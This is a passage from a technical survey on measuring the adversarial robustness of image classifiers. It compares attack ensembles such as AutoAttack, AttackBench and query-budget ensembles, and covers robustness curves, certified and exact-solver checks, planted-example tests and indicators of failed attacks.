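Several of these methods have been tested on the same network, the WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 in 2020. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 91.10%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PMA | 65.95% |
| AutoAttack | 65.88% |
| Composite Adversarial Attacks, searched for this model | 65.87% |
| PMA+ | 65.86% |
| AutoAE | 65.83% |
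| PMA with 16 other attacks | 65.82% |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 65.78% |

The attacks' results differ by at most 0.17 percentage points, or 17 images out of 10,000. On a network like this, compute is a better reason to choose between them than accuracy.

AutoAE, Adaptive Auto Attack, MALT and PMA+ all depend on gradients throughout, so they may be less reliable on networks that mislead gradients. None of their main tests included the network of Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack had made a large difference. An evaluator could run one of these attacks first and then add Square Attack as a safeguard, but this would use up much of the computation saved.

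On ordinary robust networks, Adaptive Auto Attack and PMA+ appear to meet the condition RobustBench's maintainers set for replacing AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's two most compute-intensive attacks still protect against failures that the newer tests barely covered.

The published speed-ups can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models and processors, and some are measured in time, others in passes or iterations. The accuracy column below gives each method's robust accuracy minus AutoAttack's, so a negative number means the method found more errors than AutoAttack. Most of the tested models predate 2025.

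| Method | Reported saving | What the saving measures | Models in the accuracy comparison | Difference from AutoAttack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Adversarial Attacks (2020) | 6 times faster | Running time | 13, with a new search for each | −0.15 to +0.02 |
| AutoAE (2022) | At most 1,000 iterations | Iterations, without the search | 45 | −3.28 to 0, with the largest value in doubt |
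| Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) | 10.4 times fewer forward and 5.4 times fewer backward passes | Average number of passes on CIFAR models | 47 | −0.46 to −0.02 |
| MALT (2024) | 3.4 to 5.2 times faster | Running time on the same processor | 9 | −0.07 to 0 |
| PMA (2024) | 31 times faster | Running time on one ImageNet model | 29 | −0.03 to +0.37 |
| PMA+ (2024) | 4 times faster | Running time | 29 | −0.15 to −0.02 |
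| PGD with cycle detection (2025) | 42% to 96% fewer iterations on 10 of 12 models | Iterations compared with plain PGD, not AutoAttack | 4 ImageNet models | +1.73 to +9.21 |

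## Attack benchmarks: ensembles built to a query budget and scored against the best known attack

An attack benchmark compares attacks by running them on the same models with the same number of queries. AttackBench, the main example, also scores attacks on the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the radius. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used such scores to build attack ensembles for a chosen number of queries and compared them with AutoAttack.

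### Why one radius can mislead

Either of two classifiers can look much more robust than the other, depending on the radius. Suppose half of classifier A's test images are very close to a decision boundary and half are very far from one, while all of classifier B's are at distance 1.5 from one. At radius 1, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. At radius 2, A still has 50%, but B has 0%.

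Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead of one point on it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed that curves cross on real data. They ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways:

| Training method (Risse and colleagues) | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
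|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. At 8/255 it trails the next-worst method by only one point, which could be an attack error because PGD gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The change of leader is more certain, because adversarial training leads the robust loss by five points at 1/255 and trails it by 19 at 8/255.

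Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two disjoint sets of radii, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. Yet of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one radius.

A fixed radius can also distort training. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, one defence's curves changed slope near the radius used in training. The method may have moved the decision boundaries just past that radius, which would improve the reported figure without making the network much more robust in general.

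### How a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve

A fixed-radius attack needs a new run for every point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB needs only one, because it returns the size $d_i$ of the smallest harmful perturbation it found for each image. The estimated robust accuracy at any radius is then

$$\hat R(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon].$$

If five images have distances 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, robust accuracy is 60% at radius 0.02 and 20% at 0.04. A distance of 0 means that the network mislabels the image without an attack. Each $d_i$ can be too large but not too small, so the estimated curve is never below the true one.

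Minimum-norm attacks differ in how they balance the two aims of causing an error and staying close to the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the two aims together with a weight, which it has to tune for every image. FAB moves along the decision boundary. A third group runs PGD with a radius that changes at every step. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced, belongs to this group. At each iteration it updates the radius by one of three rules and then moves the image:

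1. Before the first error, FMN sets the radius to the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. Like FAB, it makes this estimate from the gradient, treating the boundary as flat.
2. If the current point is an error, FMN saves it if it is the closest so far and shrinks the radius by a small fraction.
3. If FMN has found an error before but the network classifies the current point correctly, it enlarges the radius by the same fraction.
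4. It takes a gradient step that reduces the true class's lead over the best wrong class, then projects the result onto the new radius and clips the pixel values.

The fraction shrinks towards zero during the run, so the search swings across the boundary in smaller and smaller movements.

FMN still has settings, and Pintor and colleagues measured how much they matter. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation was 0.032 with the best settings for each image and 0.034 with one setting for all images. FAB's rose from 0.033 to 0.038, so FMN loses less from fixed settings. *HO-FMN* (2024) recovers such losses by tuning FMN automatically with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. This brings back the tuning stage for each configuration that fixed ensembles were meant to remove.

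### Equal query limits and the optimality index

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack ran with its default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image.

AttackBench enforces the limit with a wrapper around the model that counts forward and backward passes, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found at any point, because some implementations return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

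Fixed-radius attacks such as Auto-PGD need a search over radii to compete. In $\ell_\infty$ the search starts at 1/255, doubling the radius after a failure and halving it after a success. Once one radius has failed and another has succeeded, the search repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, six more attempts narrow the gap to a sixteenth of 1/255. The 2,000 queries are split across these ten attempts, so each gets about 200.

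To score the attacks, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. These distances form the best known curve for that model. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the radius at which the best known curve reaches zero, $A^*$ the area under that curve, and $A$ the area under the curve of the attack being scored, both measured up to $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality index is

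$$\text{index}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

An attack that finds no adversarial examples leaves an area of $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ and scores 0, and an attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1. With an accuracy of 0.9, an end radius of 10, and areas of 4.2 for the attack and 4.0 for the best known curve, the index is $(9-4.2)/(9-4.0)=0.96$. The areas differ by 0.2 over a range of 10, so the attack's robust accuracy was on average 2 points higher than the best known curve.

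The end radius depends on the single hardest image, so one image can shift the index. Suppose one image in 10,000 withstands every attack up to radius 20, while the rest of the example stays the same. The areas hardly change, but $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ doubles to 18 and the attack's score rises to $13.8/14.0=0.986$. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 can therefore understate the difference between two attacks, and scores for different models are only loosely comparable.

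### Which attacks and implementations did well

AttackBench averages the index over the models of each dataset. The leaders were:

| Norm | Best attack on CIFAR-10 | Index | Best attack on ImageNet | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD | 98.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, tied with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD | 99.2% |

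The other three are minimum-norm attacks. σ-zero changes as few pixels as possible, DDN adjusts the length and direction of an $\ell_2$ perturbation separately, and PDPGD adjusts the perturbation together with a weight on the misclassification constraint. Auto-PGD did well even though it was designed for a fixed radius and had only about 100 iterations per attempt in the search. No attack reached 100%, so each one did worse than another in the pool on some images.

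FAB is missing from the top five in every norm, mainly because of one model. On the CIFAR-10 network of Xiao and colleagues, which masks gradients, the original FAB code had an $\ell_\infty$ index of 0.8%, while Auto-PGD reached 95.8%. FAB found errors for 97.4% of the images, but they were so far from the original images that they gave almost no information about robustness to small changes. On another network in the same test, FAB's index was 98.1%. An attack that scores 97% on four models and 1% on a fifth averages about 78%, so a mediocre attack and a strong one that fails badly on a single model can have the same five-model average.

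Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attacks. Under $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the queries at large radii, so the search ended before it reached small ones. They would not weaken the same code at a fixed radius with no query limit.

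On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the version in Adversarial Library, a collection by Rony and Ben Ayed, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy and the library used DLR. But the two losses gave similar results on most ordinary networks in Croce and Hein's tests, so the loss alone is unlikely to account for the 58-point gap.

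The benchmark also exposed code that crashed or did nothing. When the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD received images in batches, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never attacked them. With one image at a time, it matched the leaders at about 98.5%. In the batched test on the network of Xiao and colleagues, its published index is 56.4%, although the formula would give zero, so failures must have received more credit than the definition allows. The low scores are therefore unreliable, but the leading scores are more reliable because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

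*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to choose attacks for robustness tests. Given these results, the choice has to cover the library and its default settings as well as the attack.

### Building an ensemble for a fixed number of queries

Scionis and colleagues see two limits in AttackBench. It scores attacks one at a time, although a weaker attack may break images that a stronger one misses. It also gives every attack the same number of queries, although some find nearly everything they will find in the first 100 or 200. They therefore ask how to divide $Q$ queries per image among a pool of attacks.

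Let $q_a$ be the number of queries for attack $a$, with 0 meaning that the ensemble leaves it out, and let $I(q)$ be the ensemble's optimality index averaged over a set of models. The problem is

$$\max_q\ I(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a q_a\le Q,\qquad q_a\le 1000.$$

The number of possible allocations grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy rule. Starting from an empty ensemble, each round considers raising one attack's allocation from $q_a$ to a larger multiple of 100, $\hat q$, and picks the change with the largest gain per added query:

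$$\frac{I(q')-I(q)}{\hat q-q_a}$$

where $q'$ is the allocation after the change. Suppose the index is 0.970. Extending attack A by 100 queries would raise it to 0.972, a gain of 0.00002 per query. Starting attack B with 500 queries would raise it to 0.985, a gain of 0.00003 per query, so the rule picks B.

AutoAE uses almost the same rule, but it counts the images broken at one radius instead of measuring the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues present their rule as a heuristic and give no guarantee like AutoAE's.

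The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks. Each has an ordinary run and runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and five also have five random restarts. A restart can join only if the ordinary run is already in the ensemble, and a target class can't get more queries than the class ranked above it. The researchers ran each attack once on the models used for building and recorded its best distance every ten queries, so the algorithm can look up what an attack would have found with any allocation. This preparation takes a lot of computation, but users of the finished ensembles don't have to repeat it.

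The pool includes one new attack, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. It estimates the first radius from the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius towards the best distance after a misclassification and enlarges it otherwise. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. Like Auto-PGD, the attack halves the step size at checkpoints if progress has slowed, then continues from the best adversarial example. One run therefore replaces the ten attempts in AttackBench's search.

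Because allocations only grow, each of the ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries contains the smaller ones, so a user can start with the smallest and resume later. In the largest ensemble, the new Auto-PGD gets 75% of the queries under $\ell_1$, about 63% under $\ell_\infty$ and 24% under $\ell_2$. DDN, the leading $\ell_2$ attack in AttackBench, gets none. This may be because the two studies use different models, or because an attack that is excellent alone can add little to an ensemble.

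### Index scores on 13 held-out models

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. The average index differed between the two groups by less than 0.4 points in every norm, so the allocations did not noticeably overfit to the first group.

However, the split was random, and nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or model library as one of the 17. The test is therefore good evidence for new models of familiar kinds but weak evidence for unfamiliar defences.

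AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one radius, so the researchers ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines to get a curve. The averages for AutoAttack below follow from the published scores for each model:

| Norm | Average index, AutoAttack | Average index, 4,000 queries | Average index, 12,000 queries | Models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
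|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |

Under $\ell_0$, for which AutoAttack has no version, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

The scores of nearly 100% mean only that the ensembles come close to the full pool. If every attack in the pool missed nearby adversarial examples for the same 100 images, the best known curve would be too high and the index would not change. This problem affects the comparison with AutoAttack less. For a given model, the attack with the smaller area under its curve has the higher index regardless of the best known curve, apart from the choice of end radius.

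Interpolating with straight lines is a more serious weakness. If the radii are evenly spread over the images' distances, robust accuracy falls by about ten points between neighbouring radii, and the true curve could take any falling path between them. In the earlier example with an end radius of 10, the area could be wrong by up to about 0.5 and the index by 0.1. Real curves are smooth enough to make the error much smaller, but AutoAttack's average deficit under $\ell_\infty$ is only 0.0034. A curve that flattens out as it falls lies below the straight lines, so interpolation would count against AutoAttack there. The $\ell_2$ advantage of 0.024 is less likely to come from interpolation error.

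### Accuracy at the standard radii

Robust accuracy at the radius that AutoAttack normally uses needs no interpolation. The results there are less favourable to the new ensembles:

| Norm | AutoAttack's average queries per image | Models matched or beaten with 4,000 queries | With 8,000 | With 12,000 | Average difference from AutoAttack with 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1,565 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
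| $\ell_2$ | 4,322 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5,062 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

Under $\ell_\infty$, the most commonly used norm, the largest ensemble used more than twice as many queries as AutoAttack but was the weaker attack on eight models, giving a higher robust accuracy. It tied on four and was stronger on one. Where it was weaker, the gap was at most 0.9 points, or nine images.

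Part of the reason is that a minimum-norm attack spreads its effort over all radii, while AutoAttack concentrates on one. The mix of attacks in the ensemble may also matter. Croce and Hein found that targeting each wrong class in turn usually breaks more images than restarting an untargeted attack, but the largest $\ell_\infty$ ensemble uses only 100 of its 12,000 queries for targeted runs. The greedy rule produced that split because it improved the average curve on the 17 models used to build the ensemble.

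In $\ell_2$, even 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models. The ImageNet network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble. However, twelve of the held-out models had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and one against $\ell_0$, so none had been trained against $\ell_2$. The study's four $\ell_2$-trained networks were all in the building group, and on these the largest ensemble and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ figures therefore seem sound for $\ell_2$-trained networks, the kind that usually appears on an $\ell_2$ leaderboard, and less sound for networks tested in a norm they were not trained for.

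The new ensembles clearly save queries when estimating a whole curve, but they are a poor substitute for AutoAttack when only one $\ell_\infty$ figure is needed. At one radius, AutoAttack needed fewer queries than the 8,000-query ensemble on every held-out model. To produce a curve, it has to run again at each radius. Using the earlier estimate of about $200+9500R$ queries at a robust accuracy of $R$, ten runs spread along the curve would take roughly 45,000 queries per image, nearly four times as many as the largest ensemble.

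The ensembles also share the main weakness of the cheaper attacks in the previous section, because every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles don't give a faithful result for defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. Their 30 models don't include the gradient-masking network of Xiao and colleagues. The pool could include a black-box attack, since the method needs only a distance for each image.

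### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues use the 12,000-query ensemble to rank defences without choosing a radius. For each image, they take the perturbation size needed to make the most robust model err. These sizes define a hypothetical defence that matches the best model on every image. A model's defence index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the hypothetical defence's curve.

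The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance to the nearest known error, counting 0 for images the model already mislabels. Suppose the smallest known perturbations that fool model A on two images are 2 and 6, and those that fool model B are 4 and 4. For the imaginary defence they are 4 and 6, which average 5. Both models average 4, so both have an index of 4/5, or 0.8, although B is better at radius 3 and A is better at radius 5.

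On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, the index gives a very different order from robust accuracy at the standard radius of 0.5. Both columns of figures come from the 12,000-query ensemble:

| Defence | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank of 20 | Defence index | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | $\ell_2$ | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Augustin and colleagues | $\ell_2$ | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
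| Wang, Pang and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | $\ell_1$ | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| Maini and colleagues | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

Jiang and colleagues' network rises from 14th to third because its robust accuracy falls more slowly as the radius grows. It ranks first under $\ell_1$ but only 16th under $\ell_\infty$. The leader under $\ell_\infty$, a network by Gowal and colleagues, ranks 16th under $\ell_2$. A ranking under one norm is therefore a poor guide to the ranking under another, even when it covers every radius.

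Crossings matter less under $\ell_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose $\ell_\infty$ curves cross beyond the standard radius. At 4/255 on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network leads Chen and Lee's by 54.1% to 45.3%, but their indices are almost equal, at 75.0% and 74.1%. Most of the rank changes that Scionis and colleagues saw under $\ell_\infty$ must therefore happen at smaller radii, where the ranking approaches the ranking by ordinary accuracy.

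The defence ranking barely depends on the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The order does depend on the index's implicit equal weighting of every radius, including radii so large that few people would call the perturbation small. Risse and colleagues had already pointed out that curves don't remove the need to decide which perturbations matter, especially when the curves cross.

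Nested ensembles also let an evaluator reject a weak defence early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new curve further. Scionis and colleagues compare the networks of Maini and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues this way under $\ell_\infty$, and conclude that the Maini network is less robust at every radius. This is very probably true, since the curves are about 30 points apart at 8/255. But such a comparison doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and an attack from outside the pool could lower it below the new one.

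## Checks against known answers and tests for failed attacks

Comparing the attacks in a pool with one another won't reveal adversarial examples that they all miss. To detect that error, an evaluator needs to know the right answer from another source. A proof can provide it for some networks, and an evaluator can modify others so that adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist. Other tests take less work and check for signs that an attack has failed.

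### A network with a tight certified bound

Robust accuracy lies between any certified lower bound and any attack's estimate, so if the two are close, both are close to the true value. Croce and Hein reported such a case in 2020 for an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for provable robustness. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, its certified robust accuracy is 93.32%, while AutoAttack gave 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

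The two bounds also limit the error of every other estimate for this network:

| Estimate | Robust accuracy | Smallest possible overestimate | Largest possible overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 96.38% | 2.42 points | 3.06 points |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 points | 2.00 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 0.92 points | 1.56 points |
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 2.88 points | 3.52 points |
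| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 points | 0.65 points |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | 0 points | 0.64 points |

Without an attack, the network classifies 9,838 images correctly. The certificate guarantees that at most 506 of these can be broken. AutoAttack broke 442, which is at least 87% of the images that can be broken. Square Attack by itself broke 441 of the 442.

This check works for few networks, because certified bounds are often far too low. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that on small MNIST networks, the best certified $\ell_\infty$ bound on the smallest harmful perturbation was less than half the true size. A network robust at radius 0.1 could therefore be certified only up to about 0.05. A wide gap between the two bounds thus doesn't show which of them is wrong.

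### Attacks compared with exact solvers

An exact solver closes the gap by either finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists. The 2017 study turned the network into a set of linear constraints with on–off switches. Suppose a ReLU receives an input $x$ that must lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Its output $y$ then satisfies

$$y\ge x,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le ua,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

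Setting the switch $a$ to 1 forces $y=x$, and setting it to 0 forces $y=0$. The solver searches over the settings of all the switches. A unit needs no switch if the solver can show that the unit stays on or stays off for every allowed perturbation. In one network with 4,804 units, only about 121 per image needed a switch, and each image took 3.5 seconds on average.

For some networks, the study settled every image in the MNIST test set. Its results, converted here from error rates, show how much PGD had missed:

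| Network | Radius | PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overestimate | Share of breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points | 11% |
| Same design, trained for radius 0.2 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points | 18% |
| Same design, trained for radius 0.3 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points | 21% |
| Same design, trained for radius 0.4 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points | 43% |
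| Fully connected network, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 points | 12% |

PGD was far more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the allowed set. The largest network in the study was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 units. At a radius of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, and PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

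Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared distances to adversarial examples instead. They used nine networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining three designs with three training methods. They ran seven simple attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, on about 2,250 images from each dataset and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. An exact solver then found the true nearest one. The closest examples the attacks found were on average 4.09% farther from the original images than the true nearest ones on MNIST, and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10.

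A small error in distance can still affect estimated robust accuracy at a fixed radius. With a 4% overestimate and a radius of 8/255, the attacks miss images whose true distance is between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. If robust accuracy falls by five percentage points for every 1/255 increase in radius in that region, the estimate is about 1.5 points too high.

More computation hardly improved the estimates. With faster settings, the same attacks gave average errors of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The faster runs took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, which used slower attacks and an exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The attacks' distances also followed the true ones closely, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, so Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting the overestimate with a fitted line. Fitting that line, however, requires exact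 distances for similar images and networks.

These results may be more favourable than they would be for large models. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and none classified more than 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas networks on RobustBench typically have tens of millions of parameters and much higher accuracy. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images that the solver could not settle, 12% of the total on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

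The exclusions matter because solvers work best on networks that are also easy for gradient attacks. If few units can switch on or off within the allowed set, the network is nearly linear there and its gradient is a good guide for an attack. In the 2017 study, when the 4,804-unit network had adversarial training instead of training for certification, the solver needed an on-off switch for about 546 units per image, and its average time rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. The results showed only that robust accuracy was between 92.79% and 95.79%, so PGD's estimate of 95.90% was between 0.11 and 3.11 points too high.

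Neither study tested AutoAttack. Both show that ordinary attacks can come close to the known answers on small, regular networks, but neither includes any of the unusual defences on which attacks fail badly.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a test with a known answer that works on large networks. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the attack from the defence's own evaluation. If the attack doesn't find that example, its failure on the original network is weak evidence of robustness.

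For each test image, the construction works as follows.

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw 999 random points from the inner part of the allowed set, up to 95% of the radius, and label them 0 together with the original image. Draw one point from a corner of the allowed set and label it 1.
3. Pass all the points through the retained layers and train a new last layer to separate the two labels. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
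4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original network's, and move its decision boundary close to the planted point.
5. Run the attack from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any allowed point that the new classifier labels 1.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95 to pass. They also ran the test with random points in place of the attack, because the attack's score means very little if random points do just as well.

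When a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the planted point must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so a sound attack must also pass a reversed test, which requires it to find a misclassified input that the detector rejects.

The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the remaining two:

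| Defence | Score of the original attack | Score of the new attack | Published robust accuracy | New robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, guided training | 0.04 | 1.00 | 60.15% | At most 1% |
| Yang and colleagues, detector | 0.26, and 0.63 with the goal reversed | 0.99 | 99% | Below 12% |

In the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. Freezing these statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 fixed the problem. Yang and colleagues had attacked only the classifier, so the new attack also matched the features of an ordinary input to get past the detector.

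Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack steered the network away from its predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. This bug had no effect in the test because the altered classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, which evaluated feature scattering, random points alone succeeded on more than 75% of images, even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

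The difficulty of the test needs tuning, which brings back some of the judgement that fixed attacks avoid. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it then does much better than random points. They examined the effect of difficulty on the defence from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019). On the original network, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 32.32%, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. As the test became harder, the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the test correctly identified FAB as the strongest attack.

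Four of the improved attacks that had broken defences still failed the test. Two of them, used on Mustafa and colleagues' network and on adversarial interpolation, came from AutoAttack. They had greatly lowered the measured robust accuracy, but the true value could be lower still.

An evaluator can't run AutoAttack unchanged in this test, because the altered classifier has only two classes and the targeted DLR loss needs at least four logits. The evaluator would have to use another loss, such as the margin loss, and would then be testing a slightly different ensemble. A pass also shows only that the attack can find an error in the altered network, through the defence's inner layers. The test may miss a fault connected with the original last layer.

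### Six indicators of a failed attack

A low score in the planted-answer test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead examine the attack as it runs. Their six indicators each correspond to a known fault and a repair:

| Indicator | What it measures | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Whether the gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
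| Unstable predictions | How much the loss varies very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | Whether the attack found an error but returned a later point that isn't one | Save the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | Whether the loss was still improving at the end | Use more iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | Whether an example that fools a substitute network fails on the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
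| Unconstrained attack failure | Whether the attack fails even with no limit on the radius | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 and calculate the average relative change in the loss. The indicator is positive if this reaches 10%. For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss found by iteration $i$ of an attack that minimises its loss. The indicator is positive if

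$$\frac{\hat L^{(n-10)}-\hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}\ge 0.01.$$

If the best loss falls from 4 to 1 over the whole run and from 1.06 to 1 over the last ten iterations, those ten iterations account for 0.06/3, or 2%, of the total decrease, so the attack should run for longer.

Pintor and colleagues found the "silent success" fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. A wrapper like AttackBench's fixes it with almost no overhead.

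They then repaired the evaluations of seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table also includes Auto-PGD with its usual settings:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Attack the logits |
| Largest activations only | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Average over 2,000 random changes |
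| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Average over 200 random changes |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 iterations instead of 10 |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | More iterations and normalised gradients |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Approximate the compression in the backward pass |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | More iterations and a loss that avoids the extra class |

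On four of the seven defences, the better Auto-PGD run required no manual work and estimated robust accuracy to within two points of the repaired attack. On the other three, its estimates were 12, 19 and 50 points too high. The indicators separated these two groups well. Both Auto-PGD runs triggered the unstable-predictions indicator on the random-transformations defence and the largest-activations defence, and both triggered the transfer-failure indicator on JPEG compression. Neither run triggered either indicator on the other four defences.

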